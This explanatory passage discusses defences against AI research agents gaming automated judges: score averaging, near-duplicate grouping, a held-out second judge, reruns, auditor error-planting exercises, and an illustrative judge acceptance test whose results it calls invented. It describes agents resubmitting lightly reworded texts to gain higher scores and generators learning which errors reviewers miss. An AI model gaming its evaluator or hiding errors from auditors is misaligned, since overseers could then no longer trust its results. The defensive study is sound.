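**Averaging all the scores a text receives**, instead of keeping the highest, removes most of the incentive to resubmit it, but the system must fix the number of scores in advance. Otherwise, with a noise spread of 1 point, an agent that stops after a good first score and requests a second only after a bad one would still gain about 0.2 points on average.

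A judge should be harder to game if the system refuses to regrade duplicates. A simple program can recognise a text that the loop has already graded and return the existing score. Agents may respond by changing a few words, as they did in Arcadia's blog-post experiment, so the system should also group nearly identical texts and give them one shared average score. Arithmetic and the resubmissions seen in the Arcadia and Anthropic experiments support this rule, but that evidence doesn't include a controlled test. The rule needs an exception for genuine corrections, since fixing one wrong number can change a result without changing much text.

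One safeguard is a second judge that has no influence on selection. The research loop selects candidates using the first judge's scores, and the second judge grades a sample of the winners. If the first judge's scores keep rising and the second's don't, the loop is probably exploiting the first judge's preferences.

Shared errors limit this check as well. In the earlier example where candidates differed little in substance, the best of 100 scored 3.6 points above average but was only 0.16 better. Substance had a variance of 0.09, and the judge's errors, from presentation and noise together, had a variance of 2. If the second judge's errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first's, it would on average place the winner this far above average:

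3.6 × (0.09 + 0.39 × 2) / (0.09 + 2) = 1.5 points

The second judge would reveal more than half of the inflation but would still overstate the real gain nearly tenfold. It also stops being useful as a separate check if the designers keep adjusting the loop until both judges give high scores, because they are then selecting on both.

**Rerunning winning experiments** with different random seeds or test cases removes the luck in the original result and can expose results that the generator invented. Zhang and colleagues reran their leading solver on new puzzles with 1,810 variables. It typically needed about 125,300 steps, compared with about 95,500 in the search records for puzzles of the same size. They measured the two figures somewhat differently, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The solver was still about 25 times faster than the tuned baseline, so most of its advantage was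 real.

Rerunning an experiment checks only what the experiment measures. It can confirm a gain on a benchmark, but not that the benchmark was a good choice or that the paper's broader claims are true.

### What human auditors can miss

Human reviewers can check claims against code and logs, and notice problems that no checklist mentions. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that human review can also miss systematic errors. They consider a plan in which AI agents would do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and developers would rely on the agents' findings to decide whether the next system is safe.

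Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a system's behaviour in the outside world. Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in automated research could be harder to find:

- **Training for approval:** if people reward work that looks correct, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.
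- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** agents make errors that a human researcher wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might, for example, give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- **Shared origins:** agents with the same training are likely to repeat one another's errors.
- **Volume:** agents produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.
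- **Arguments beyond human understanding:** future systems may use reasoning that no reviewer can follow.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a collection of papers even if every paper is sound. Ten papers may all suggest that a system is safe while relying on the same untested assumption. By the formula for panels, ten findings whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones.

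Splitting the judge's task into smaller questions helps only partly. Some of those questions will still need difficult judgements, and somebody has to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent. Adding up the ticks on a checklist doesn't account for how the pieces of evidence are related.

This argument concerns future research and does not measure how often auditors fail. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI output are relatively easy to catch, and that in most fields later experiments expose mistakes. They worry most about alignment because a false conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The argument is weaker for a loop that improves image classifiers, because the feedback is much better.

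Research groups can test how well their auditors catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. In a small version, if a group planted 20 errors in papers its auditors were about to check and they found 12, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. The rate for real errors could be lower, especially if the generator has learned from earlier reviews which mistakes people notice.

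### An acceptance test for a new judge

Suppose a group wants a new judge to score research proposals from 1 to 10 and choose between pairs of them. It could run the five tests below before letting the judge select any proposals. The thresholds are suggestions, not established standards, and the results are invented.

| Test | Proposed threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat scores | Reliability of at least 0.8 among current candidates | 0.61 for one score, 0.82 for an average of three: pass |
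| Order swaps | Fewer than 10 extra changes of choice per 100 pairs | 3, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5: pass |
| Cosmetic rewrites | Average rise no more than a quarter of the fall when substance gets worse | Rise of 0.15, fall of 1.2: pass |
| Weakened substance | Prefers a plain original to a weakened, polished version in at least 90% of pairs | 94 of 100: pass |
| Anchors with current winners | Youden's J among winners at least half its value for ordinary proposals | 0.10 among winners, 0.60 for ordinary proposals: fail |

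The judge scores 100 current candidates twice. One set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the differences between the two sets have a standard deviation of 0.7. The noise in a single score is therefore 0.7/√2 = 0.5, and reliability is 1 − 0.5²/0.8² = 0.61. Averaging three scores raises reliability to 0.82, so the group should plan to score each candidate three times. The test should use current candidates because almost any judge looks reliable on a mixture of excellent and terrible proposals.

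The judge compares 200 pairs in both orders, then compares each pair again in the original order. Its choice changes on 10% of pairs after a swap and on 7% after a repeat, so the order accounts for changes on about 3% of pairs. The research loop should still show the judge every pair in both orders.

A model makes cosmetic rewrites of 100 proposals in several styles, and a person checks that the content has stayed the same. The threshold applies to the style that raises the judge's average score the most, because a generator that learns from the judge will tend to find that style. Picking the largest of several measured increases tends to overstate it (the winner's curse), so the group should measure that style again on new proposals.

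Each weakened version lacks something that should affect the decision, such as a control experiment, but keeps the original's style. If the flaws are glaring, the score will fall sharply and both thresholds will be too easy to meet. Comparing the plain original with a polished copy of the weakened version then tests whether good writing can outweigh a real fault.

**Anchors with current winners.** A group labels 200 proposals drawn at random from the loop's output and another 100 from its current top tenth, using experiments where possible and expert judgment otherwise. Among the random proposals, the judge passes 85% of the good ones and rejects 75% of the bad ones, so J is 0.85 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.60. Of the 100 winners, 50 are good. The judge passes 45 of these and 40 of the 50 bad ones, so J is only 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.24. About 53% of the winners it passes are good,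 barely more than the 50% expected if the group chose winners at random.

A judge can pass the first four tests and still fail this one. The group chose the rewrites and flaws by guessing what might mislead a judge, while the winners contain whatever misled the previous judge. The group could now change the judge's prompt, give it the run logs or try another model. The group would then need to label new winners for the retest, since it would have used these 100 to improve the judge.
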